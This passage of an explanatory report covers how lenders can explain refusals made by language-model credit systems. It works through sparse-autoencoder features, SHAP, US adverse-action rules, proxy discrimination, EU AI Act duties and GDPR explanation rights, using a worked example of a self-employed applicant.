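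This is probably specific enough, since the comments accept a phrase as short as "length of residence". The closest entry on the sample form is "temporary or irregular employment", but the lender shouldn't tick it, because a decorator can have steady work and still receive uneven payments. It would be more useful to write "Deposits into your checking account varied widely from month to month between January and June", because the applicant would then know which record to check.

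#### Accuracy

The more specific sentence is also easier to get wrong, because the feature's label may not match what the feature responds to. To test the label, a validator can write versions of the file that differ only in whether the applicant is self-employed and whether her deposits vary. The table gives invented results for the case where the other contributions stay the same.

| Version of the file | Activity of "irregular income" | Margin for "decline" |
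|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, deposits vary (the original) | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Self-employed, deposits steady | 2.8 | 1.92 |
| Employed, deposits vary | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Employed, deposits steady | 0.1 | 0.84 |

Steady deposits lower the margin by only about 0.1, while having an employer lowers it by more than 1. The feature therefore responds mainly to self-employment, and a letter citing irregular income would be wrong. This closely resembles the circular's example of the profession, and the lender would have to name self-employment as the reason. The original sentence would have been accurate if steady deposits had lowered the margin a lot and having an employer had lowered it only a little.

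#### Rank

Under ECOA, which reasons a notice lists matters more than their order. A lender that can list only four has to decide what counts as one reason, and the size of the autoencoder can affect that decision. A larger autoencoder might split the decorator's 1.2 into "late invoices" (0.45), "varying deposits" (0.40) and "seasonal work" (0.35). Overdrafts, at 0.5, would then rank first. In a file with more problems, all three fragments could be left off the notice even though together they were the largest reason. The lender therefore has to group features that describe the same fact before ranking them, and it should define the groups in advance so that it can't use them to hide an awkward reason.

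The ranking also depends on what each feature's activity is compared with. The official comments give two benchmarks, applicants who only just passed and all applicants, but the ranking above uses zero activity. Comparing with zero is a particular problem in lending, because applicants are often refused for something they lack. If an applicant has no savings, a feature for savings is inactive and contributes nothing, so it can never appear as a reason.

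Suppose this feature lowers the margin by 0.3 per unit, and its average activity is 2.0 in files that only just passed. Compared with those files, her lack of savings raises her margin by 0.6, more than her overdrafts do. A lender that uses sparse features should therefore compare refused applicants with one of the groups in the comments, or show that its own method gives substantially similar results.

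#### Evidence in the file

An analyst can see which words made a feature most active, but those words may not be the evidence the model used. At "February: $900", the model may be responding to all the deposits listed so far. A more reliable test is to edit the list and check whether the feature's activity and the margin both fall.

The law does not require the letter to cite this evidence. But suppose February's deposit was really $4,900 and a scanning error removed the first digit. The applicant is much more likely to find the mistake if the letter mentions her deposits than if it mentions only "income". Helping applicants correct such mistakes was one purpose of the notice requirement.

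#### The unexplained fifth

The 0.4 that the features leave unexplained is harder to deal with, because the lender may not leave out a principal reason and a single hidden cause worth 0.4 would rank just behind overdrafts. The lender can't list it as "other factors", which is no more specific than the references to internal policies that Regulation B rejects. It also can't ignore the 0.4, because the model would still decline this file with both named features switched off.

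One precaution would be to let the model refuse an applicant only if switching off the named features changes its answer to "approve". All other files, including the decorator's, would go to a loan officer, who would review the record, make a new decision and give the reasons for it. This would catch many refusals that have an important hidden cause, but miss those where the hidden cause was decisive only in combination with the named features.

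Chance can also affect the result. With a margin of 2.0, a model that samples its answer from its probabilities would approve the same file about one time in eight. The lender would then have refused the decorator partly by chance, which it could not sensibly give as a reason in a letter. It can avoid this problem by comparing the margin with a fixed cut-off instead of sampling.

### Tone as a reason

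The decorator's politeness lowered the margin, so it can't be a reason for refusing her, but tone could be a reason for refusing someone else. Suppose another applicant writes a blunt covering note and her margin is 0.05. A typical note would have activated the politeness feature at 1.0 and lowered the margin by 0.1, to −0.05, and she would have got the loan.

Tone was not necessarily a principal reason. It was decisive, but so was every other factor that added more than 0.05. The methods in the official comments rank factors by how far the applicant falls short on each, so tone would be in a list of four only if fewer than four other factors ranked above it.

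If tone does make the list, the lender has to disclose it, however odd it looks, just as with the age of a car. Replacing "the tone of your letter" with "insufficient explanation of circumstances" would be inaccurate if the applicant's explanation was complete but blunt. Few lenders would want to give tone as a reason. They would do better to stop the model from using it, for example by removing the covering note, and having to state a reason can improve the decision by prompting them to do so.

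Tone may also depend on whether English is the applicant's first language. A lender that penalises blunt writing could therefore be penalising people from particular countries, however the feature is labelled.

### Features that stand in for a protected trait

Suppose a feature labelled "money sent abroad" adds 0.7 to the margin of an applicant who supports her parents in the Philippines. The payments leave her with less money for the loan, so the feature may reflect a real expense. It may also be a *proxy*, or stand-in, for a protected trait, in this case national origin. A validator can test this by writing two files with the same monthly payment, sent to parents in Manila in one file and to parents in Ohio in the other. If only the payment to Manila raises the margin, the expense can't explain the increase.

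Tests on invented files are especially useful here because Regulation B limits the information lenders may collect about protected traits. A lender might not know the national origin of its real applicants, so it can't directly compare how often it refuses each group.

There are also many possible proxies to check. According to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, CFPB examiners identified this risk at car lenders whose models used very large numbers of input variables. A typical autoencoder has even more features. Searching feature labels for words such as "nationality" isn't enough, because a proxy's label usually describes something else, and because sparse features can miss a protected trait altogether, as they did in the Bank of England's mortgage experiment.

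If the feature was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, but disclosure doesn't make the refusal lawful. In the example, giving the reason as "regular payments to family" would be inaccurate, because the same payments to Ohio didn't count against the applicant. "Payments to the Philippines" would be accurate and would give the applicant good evidence for a discrimination claim.

Her chances under federal law are less clear than they were. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful, even without proof of intent, if it hurt a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. The April rule removed this principle. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a new official comment prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies that the lender designed or applied with intent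 to discriminate. Disparate-impact claims may still be possible under state law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

This test of intent is awkward to apply to a neural network because nobody designed the feature. A lender that never examined the model could argue that it didn't intend to penalise anyone for their national origin. That argument would be weaker for a lender that kept using the model after its validator reported the Manila result, because the report would show that the lender knew about it. Interpretability research could therefore increase a lender's legal risk under the new rule, which discourages lenders from looking for proxies. They still have a reason to look, because they could face state and housing claims.

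The rule may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to overturn it (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it has applied since July 21. The parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. If the court sets the rule aside, a lender that built its lending model around it might have to test for disparate impact again.

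### SHAP on the same file

SHAP can also explain why the language model refused the decorator, but the inputs are then the words of the file instead of named variables. An exact calculation for 1,000 words would take 2^1000 runs of the model, so software has to sample combinations of words. Many of these combinations aren't normal text, and some reverse the facts. If SHAP removes "never" from "I have never missed a payment", the model's input describes an applicant who has missed one.

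SHAP might give high scores to "February", "900" and "overdraft". These words were inputs to the model, so SHAP seems to stay close to the legal phrase about factors actually considered. But nobody could use "February" as a reason, and a person or another language model would still have to turn the scores into sentences.

SHAP works better on passages than on single words. If the lender divides the file into 12 passages, such as the list of deposits, the overdraft notices and the covering note, calculating exact values takes 2^12, or 4,096, runs for each reference file. The lender still has to choose the reference files. SHAP might show that, compared with an ordinary file, the list of deposits added 1.1 to the margin and the overdraft notices added 0.6. The lender then knows where in the file to look, which it couldn't learn from a feature label alone.

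Another advantage of SHAP is that its contributions add up to the whole difference from the reference file. If the decorator's neighbourhood affected the model's output and the autoencoder had no feature for it, that influence would be hidden in the unexplained fifth. SHAP would assign it to the passage containing her address, where a validator might notice it.

However, SHAP doesn't show why a passage affected the model's output. The list of deposits may have counted against the decorator because the amounts vary, because they are low, or because of who paid them. Sparse features can suggest which of these to test first. A lender could therefore use SHAP to find the passage, sparse features to suggest the concept, and edited files to confirm it. The reason given in the letter would depend mainly on the results from the edited files.

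### Whether an internal concept is a "factor actually considered"

The official comments don't mention concepts inside a neural network, and neither did the two circulars. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The comparison with a loan officer favours accepting such concepts as reasons. An officer who reads six bank statements and refuses the decorator because her income is irregular has considered irregular income, even if the phrase doesn't appear in the statements, and the lender can give that as the reason. Many familiar reasons, such as excessive debts in relation to income, are also conclusions drawn from raw figures. If a network derives a similar concept from its input and that concept affects the answer, it would be strange to make the lender list individual words instead.

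The evidence that a concept affected the decision may even be better for a model than for a loan officer, because the lender can remove the concept from the model and run it again, which it can't do with an officer. The lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted, so it doesn't have to explain the network's arithmetic to the applicant.

However, the comments refer to factors "in the applicant's record" and "actually scored in the system". A sparse feature is not in the applicant's record, and the lending model didn't score it, at least not as a separate item, because it comes from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe the model's activity. That description is approximate, and training with a different seed can produce a different one. If a supposed factor appears in one description but not the other, it is hard to argue that the lender actually considered it.

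These objections are convincing against naming the feature, but they don't rule out giving the reason it suggests. The decorator's deposits are in her record, so if steady deposits would have changed the model's answer, the lender can accurately say that the variation in them counted against her. The feature, the interventions and the edited files then belong in the lender's records as evidence for that statement.

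On this reading, if a feature strongly affects refusals and nobody can work out which facts activate it, the lender would have nothing specific and accurate to tell the applicant. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model in such circumstances. The circular is no longer in effect, but it is difficult to see how a lender using such a model could satisfy the regulation.

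### Letting the language model only extract facts

A lender can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to read the file and fill in a short list of variables chosen by the lender. The lender then uses a scorecard to turn these variables into points and make the decision. The table applies an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60 to the decorator. It compares the decorator with applicants who only just passed, as in the first method in the official comments.

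| Variable | Decorator's points | Average of applicants who only just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in monthly deposits | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Overdrafts in the past six months | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Savings | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Time in current work | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Total | 39 | 62 | 23 |

The lender can write the letter without an autoencoder, listing variation in deposits, overdrafts and savings as the reasons. The system scored all three, and the shortfalls add up exactly, with nothing unexplained. The covering note's tone can affect the points only by changing the extracted values.

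A scorecard built on sparse features would depend on the labels given to them, whereas an extracted variable such as the number of overdrafts means the same thing regardless of the network.

The main new risk is that the language model extracts the wrong facts. If it gets each variable right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one mistake will appear in about 8% of files with four variables and about 33% of files with 20. Suppose the model counts three overdrafts when there was one. A letter that lists "overdrafts" would accurately describe what the lender scored, but the refusal would be based on a wrong count.

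Before refusing any applicant based on the scorecard, the lender can have someone check the values extracted from the file, which is much easier than checking a neural network's reasoning. It could also put the values in the letter, such as "We counted three overdrafts in the past six months", so the applicant can compare them with her own statements. Regulation B doesn't require this, but it would help the lender find its mistakes.

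A good scorecard variable is one that two people reading the same file would fill in the same way. If the lender asks the model to rate "financial responsibility" from 1 to 10, the scorecard will be simple, but the result will still depend on the model's unexplained judgement. Rating income stability as good, fair or poor has the same problem unless the lender defines each grade.

Extraction can also introduce discrimination. The model might count a late wage payment as a missed one more often for applicants with certain names. The lender can check for this by changing the names in a set of files and comparing the extracted values, which should be identical. If they differ, the lender can remove names before extraction, though other details may still reveal the applicant's background.

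The hybrid loses any information the language model might have used beyond the chosen variables, which may have been the reason for using a language model. A lender can measure the loss by applying both designs to past loans and comparing how well they predict defaults. If the full model does much better, sparse features could help explain why. For example, they might point to unpaid medical bills. The lender could then test this on edited files and add medical debt to the scorecard, if the law allows its use.

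## EU AI Act duties for credit-scoring systems

From December 2, 2027, companies that supply AI systems for scoring loan applicants in the EU will have to document those systems and help users interpret the results. The AI Act does not name any method of explanation, so a company could file evidence from SHAP or sparse features. The more convincing reading of the Act is that users must understand the output well enough to use it correctly, although some of the wording seems to call for insight into a model's internal workings. Unlike the US guidance on model risk, these rules are binding, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

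### Which systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals, not companies) or establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives the most detailed interpretation. Under the draft, ordinary loans, mortgages and credit-card limits count as essential services, but premium credit cards and travel loans do not. Point 5(b) would cover a system that assesses applicants and sets their interest rates in one process, but not one that only sets rates, even if it uses a credit score to do so.

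The classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, so it stays the same even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The language model that rejected the decorator's application in the US example would be high-risk in the EU even if it only made recommendations.

Because the decorator is self-employed, it is harder to tell whether the rules cover a system that scores her. The European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but it gives an example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business and falls outside the rules because it uses only business data. The decorator's business deposits are also her income, so it is unclear what "only business data" would mean in her case. A lender would be safer treating such a system as high-risk.

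Point 5(b) excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft, this exception covers only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, but it applies even if a lender also uses the result in a credit assessment. A tool that spots forged bank statements would qualify. Anti-money-laundering systems do not qualify, but they are outside point 5(b) anyway unless the bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness. The banks in the ECB's workshops used neural networks mainly for fraud detection, so the exception covers many of the models that sparse-feature methods could explain.

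A model that a bank uses solely to calculate its capital requirements is also outside the rules, but the same model is high-risk if the bank uses it to score applicants.

#### The exemption and its limit

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Scoring an applicant is profiling, so a credit-scoring model can't be exempted, however small its role.

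The exemption matters more for tools that support the credit decision. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information in them before deciding on a benefit. By analogy, a language model that summarises bank statements could be exempt if the loan officer also checks the statements. If the summary adds "irregular income, recommend refusal", the model has evaluated the applicant and the exemption no longer applies. According to Cooley, providers that rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database through a simplified procedure.

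Splitting a system into parts does not avoid the rules either. The European Commission assesses connected parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. In the hybrid design for US lenders, a language model extracted facts from the file and a scorecard made the decision. The extraction model would therefore be part of a high-risk system, even though the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

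Whether a traditional scorecard counts as AI is debatable. The Act's definition of an AI system requires it to infer from its input how to generate its output, according to the annotated text of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Adding a language model to the scorecard would probably bring the whole design under the Act.

These answers could still change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on the duties themselves will come later.

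### When the duties start and who has them

The duties were scheduled to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act and postponed them by 16 months. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations in member states.

Existing systems may have much longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the EU market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The European Commission would draw on the existing definition of a material change to a capital model to judge whether a change to a credit-scoring system is substantial. A bank could therefore use the same boosted-tree model for years without writing the instructions that Article 13 requires, while a competitor that launched an identical model in 2028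 would need them from the first day.

The Act divides its duties between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both, while a bank that buys a finished system is normally only the deployer.

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance with the Act, so no outside body will approve its choice of SHAP or sparse features before launch. An authority may still examine the documentation later.

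### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. Its main readers are the authorities, so it can be more technical than a guide for loan officers. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. The table shows what each method could contribute to the documentation for a language model that reads loan applications.

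| Annex IV item | Evidence from SHAP | Evidence from sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| The system's general logic | Average contributions of passages in the file, with the reference population | Features that most affected the answers in a sample of files, with results of interventions |
| Foreseeable sources of discrimination | Unexpected contributions, such as a large one from the address | Features that may stand in for a protected trait, with tests on edited files |
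| Measures that help deployers interpret output | Reason codes and the rules for grouping inputs | Labels, the tests of each label, and the share of the output that no feature explains |

Annex IV also requires the provider to describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which is ambiguous. If "parameters" means the factors that the system takes into account, SHAP can describe their relevance directly when the inputs are a table of variables. If it means the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, there are billions of them, and neither method can describe the relevance of each one. The first meaning is more sensible because an authority would learn little from a list that long.

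Much of the technical documentation has nothing to do with SHAP or sparse features. The provider has to explain its design choices, describe where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled them, and report accuracy for the groups of people the system will assess. If the system predicts default less accurately for applicants under 25, the provider can discover this only by comparing predictions with repayment records. SHAP or sparse features might then help explain the difference, for example by showing how the model treats short credit histories.

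### Instructions that let deployers interpret the output

Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also give deployers instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to them.

A provider using SHAP could include a page explaining how to read the contributions, with the reference population and a warning that a large contribution from card utilisation does not mean a small repayment will lower the score. A provider using sparse features could include a short glossary of the concepts that most often affect decisions, with the kinds of text that activate each feature and the kinds it misses. A list of all 16,000 features of an autoencoder might be complete, but it would not be concise or clear.

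Neither sparse-feature nor circuit explanations show what the score means. If the system gives an applicant a 12% risk of default, a loan officer first needs to know whether about 12 in 100 applicants with that score default. The officer also needs to know when not to trust the score, perhaps because the provider never tested the system on people who had recently moved to the country. That information comes from the provider's performance tests.

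#### Internal mechanism or usable output?

Article 13 can be read as requiring insight into a system's internal mechanism, because it requires transparency about the system's "operation", not just its output. The Act's preamble also says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Lawmakers were responding to a problem noted in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, which is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, making unfair treatment hard to assess. On this reading, SHAP alone would not be enough for a neural network, because it can show which passages raised a score but not how the network combined them.

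The rest of the article favours a less demanding reading. Systems need only be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use the output, and the article's next sentence requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system had to reveal its mechanism. Such a requirement would also exclude nearly all systems built on large neural networks, since sparse features and circuits explain them only in part. The Act's separate list of banned practices does not include scoring applicants with a neural network.

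aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, fits this reading. It treats explainability techniques as something that contributes to transparent operation, alongside other engineering practices.

The usable-output reading is therefore stronger, although no court has had to decide the question because the duty does not yet apply. This reading is still demanding. Suppose a provider writes in the instructions that the model penalises irregular income, but it actually penalises self-employment, as in the decorator's case. Loan officers who follow the instructions will misinterpret the output for every self-employed applicant with steady earnings. The provider may therefore need interventions or edited files to check its instructions, even though Article 13 does not require it to describe the network's internals to the deployer.

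### Human oversight and over-reliance

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something has gone wrong, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

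An explanation can make that tendency worse, because a refusal that comes with a sensible reason is more persuasive than a bare score. The table gives invented results for a test in which loan officers review the system's recommendations on 200 past loans. The system's recommendation was right for 160 loans and wrong for 40.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers accepted | 136 | 152 |
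| Wrong recommendations that officers rejected | 24 | 16 |
| Correct decisions in total | 160 | 168 |

With explanations, the officers made more correct decisions overall but caught only 40% of the system's mistakes, down from 60%. Whichever explanation method it uses, a provider should report both results, because the overall result alone would not show the drop in mistakes caught, which is the problem relevant to Article 14.

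SHAP could help officers oversee the system by showing them which passage to reread before they accept a recommendation. With sparse features, the system could warn an officer when the named features don't fully account for a refusal. This warning may reduce over-reliance more than giving the officer another reason would, but the provider would have to test that too.

Neither sparse-feature nor circuit explanations can give an officer the time or authority to disagree. If a bank allows two minutes per file and requires a written justification for every override, officers will probably accept most recommendations.

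### The deployer's duties

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first using a credit-scoring system. Applicants have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

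None of these duties requires a deployer to develop its own explanation method. A bank could store SHAP contributions or the activity of sparse features with each decision and use them for monitoring, as in the US payments example. The bank has to check the input data separately, because neither record would reveal errors in it.

A lender that buys scores from a credit bureau may have to obtain instructions for the scoring system by contract. Article 13 entitles deployers to these instructions, but in one of its examples the European Commission treats the bureau as the deployer and the lender as a third party that receives the score.

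#### What existing bank governance covers

Banks must already follow EU rules on internal governance, and these count towards some of the AI Act's duties. The Act treats a bank that complies with them as having met its monitoring duty as a deployer and most of its duty as a provider to run a *quality management system*, the set of procedures that keeps development and testing under control. As a provider, the bank still needs specific arrangements for AI risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents, although it can combine the risk management with its existing procedures. It can keep the technical documentation and logs that the Act requires with its banking records.

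These rules do not replace Articles 11, 13 and 14. A model validation report, including one prepared for the ECB, could supply much of the technical documentation. But validators and loan officers need different information, so the bank would still have to write usable instructions and test whether its staff notice the system's mistakes.

### The missing standards

A provider can show compliance more easily by following *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a system meeting such a standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

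CEN and CENELEC have finished one standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14. Banks probably need this standard least, because their governance rules already cover most of the quality management duty.

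The standards that matter most for explanations are still drafts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft on transparency that is not specific to any sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists another on human oversight, which the German public could comment on until October 7.

The final harmonised standards are unlikely to prescribe SHAP or sparse features. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes such standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. The Commission also wants them to reflect the state of the art, which it defines partly by what people in the field accept as good practice. SHAP is closer to accepted practice than sparse features are, because lenders already use it widely.

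The European Commission also asked for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, which could help a newer method. For example, a standard could require that correcting the factors named in an explanation reverses a stated share of refusals. A provider could then use any method that passed on its own system. Without such a criterion, the provider has to choose its own tests and defend them to the authority.

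### A scoring system built on another company's model

If a bank builds a system that scores loan files with another company's general-purpose language model, and puts it into service under its own name for its own use, the bank is both provider and deployer, even if it wrote only the prompt and the software around the model. It therefore has to produce the documentation and instructions itself. A bank can also take on the provider's duties by telling its staff to score applicants with a general-purpose chat assistant, because those duties fall on whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

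The model's developer must generally provide documentation to companies that build on the model, covering its capabilities and limitations and including basic information about the training data. This helps the bank complete its file, but the developer does not have to explain individual outputs or supply sparse features. The bank and the developer also need a written agreement on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. Because the Act protects trade secrets, the agreement might not include access to the model's internals.

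With a closed model, the bank could still run SHAP on passages of the loan file if it can see the model's probabilities or estimate them from repeated runs. It could also run the model on edited versions of the file. Good evidence of this kind could be enough under the usable-output reading of Article 13, but under the mechanism reading the bank could not comply unless the developer gave it much more access.

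An open-weight model would let the bank use both methods, but it may come with less documentation. The Act exempts developers of many free and open-source models from the duty to provide documentation to companies that build on them. The bank must still meet its own duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This rule does not cover a bank that builds on another company's model, and Cooley notes that national authorities keep primary responsibility for financial institutions. Such a bank will therefore probably have to defend its explanations to a financial supervisor.

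If the developer updates or replaces a rented model, the bank may also have to reassess its scoring system, even though it changed nothing itself. The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance. The bank would then have to repeat the SHAP calculations and the tests on edited files, and check that the instructions still describe how the system behaves. This would be much easier if the contract guaranteed notice of updates and access to the old version until the bank had finished testing.

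## The EU applicant's right to an explanation

An applicant in the EU can ask how an automated system actually used her data to refuse her, and the answer has to be short and clear enough for her to use. Neither a SHAP ranking nor a list of sparse features meets that standard by itself. The EU's highest court has suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A lender can use sparse features to find such an answer and defend it before a judge, but the applicant doesn't need to see them.

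### When a credit score is itself a decision

The right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

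Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and about its significance and expected consequences. She has to ask for it, whereas a US lender must offer its reasons with every refusal.

A lender might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the score only informs a decision that someone else takes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a score from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, a German bank had used the score to refuse OQ a loan, and OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data. SCHUFA had not made the lending decision.

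The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (ruling quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, so a company needs an exception even if nobody objects. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law provided an exception.

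The judgment matters for explanations because the agency knows how it calculated the score and the bank usually doesn't, so an applicant who could question only the bank would learn little about how it was calculated.

The judgment applies less clearly to a model that a bank runs itself. A loan officer who nearly always follows the bank's own model is in much the same position as the German bank, but one who properly reviews each file probably takes the decision outside Article 22. People made most of the decisions at the banks in the ECB's workshops, so the GDPR right may depend on how closely those people follow the model.

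### What the company has to explain

The leading case on the content of an explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

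An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so. CK then took the city to court. The second court asked an expert what the company should hand over, and the expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

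The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. For a scorecard, disclosing this list would come close to publishing the model.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The company must give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. But the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how.

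The Court based this on the purpose of the right. People can't effectively give their view of a decision or contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. An explanation therefore has to help the applicant argue with the lender, which is different from helping her get a loan next time.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal test, although the Court doesn't use the term "faithfulness". If the Austrian court found that the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the real one. A lender therefore can't meet its duty to explain with a clear description of a simpler model that it didn't use.

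The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require one and left the Austrian court to judge whether it would be enough.

#### Trade secrets

If part of the explanation contains other people's personal data or something the company considers a trade secret, the company must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a member state can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

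An explanation may therefore serve both an applicant who needs a few clear sentences and a judge or expert who can examine the technical evidence. A bank that rents a closed model still has to explain the decision, even though it may have little technical evidence to hand over.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, in this case the lender. The article originated in a late amendment by the European Parliament, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion written for the Austrian government. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, including credit-scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe that it harms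 her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision process and of the main elements of the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. Wendehorst and Dorffner read it as covering any use that could materially influence the result, although they concede that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for it. The lender has to explain the system's role as well as its output. SHAP, sparse features and counterfactuals can't explain that role because they describe the model, not what the loan officer did with its recommendation, so the lender needs its own record of what the officer checked.

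#### Whether it has effect yet

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The EU's amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably gives refused loan applicants nothing in practice before December 2, 2027. One reason is that Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, and the article that defines that category is in a postponed section. This reason isn't decisive, because Article 86 also refers to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

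The exemption for systems already in use when the postponed rules start is a stronger reason. The amended Article 111(2) exempts the operators of those systems from "this Regulation", not just from the postponed sections. Operators include deployers, and Article 86 is part of the regulation. Any credit-scoring system used to refuse someone before December 2, 2027 must already be in service by then, so its deployer has no duty under Article 86 at that point.

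An applicant could reply that lawmakers wanted to give providers more time, as stated in the EU's recital, and not to suspend an individual right. A court might accept that, but the text of Article 111(2) supports the opposite reading. Because the exemption continues after 2027, two people refused on the same day in 2028 could have different rights.

Article 86 also gives way where other EU law already provides the same right. For consumer loans, it does.

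### The Consumer Credit Directive

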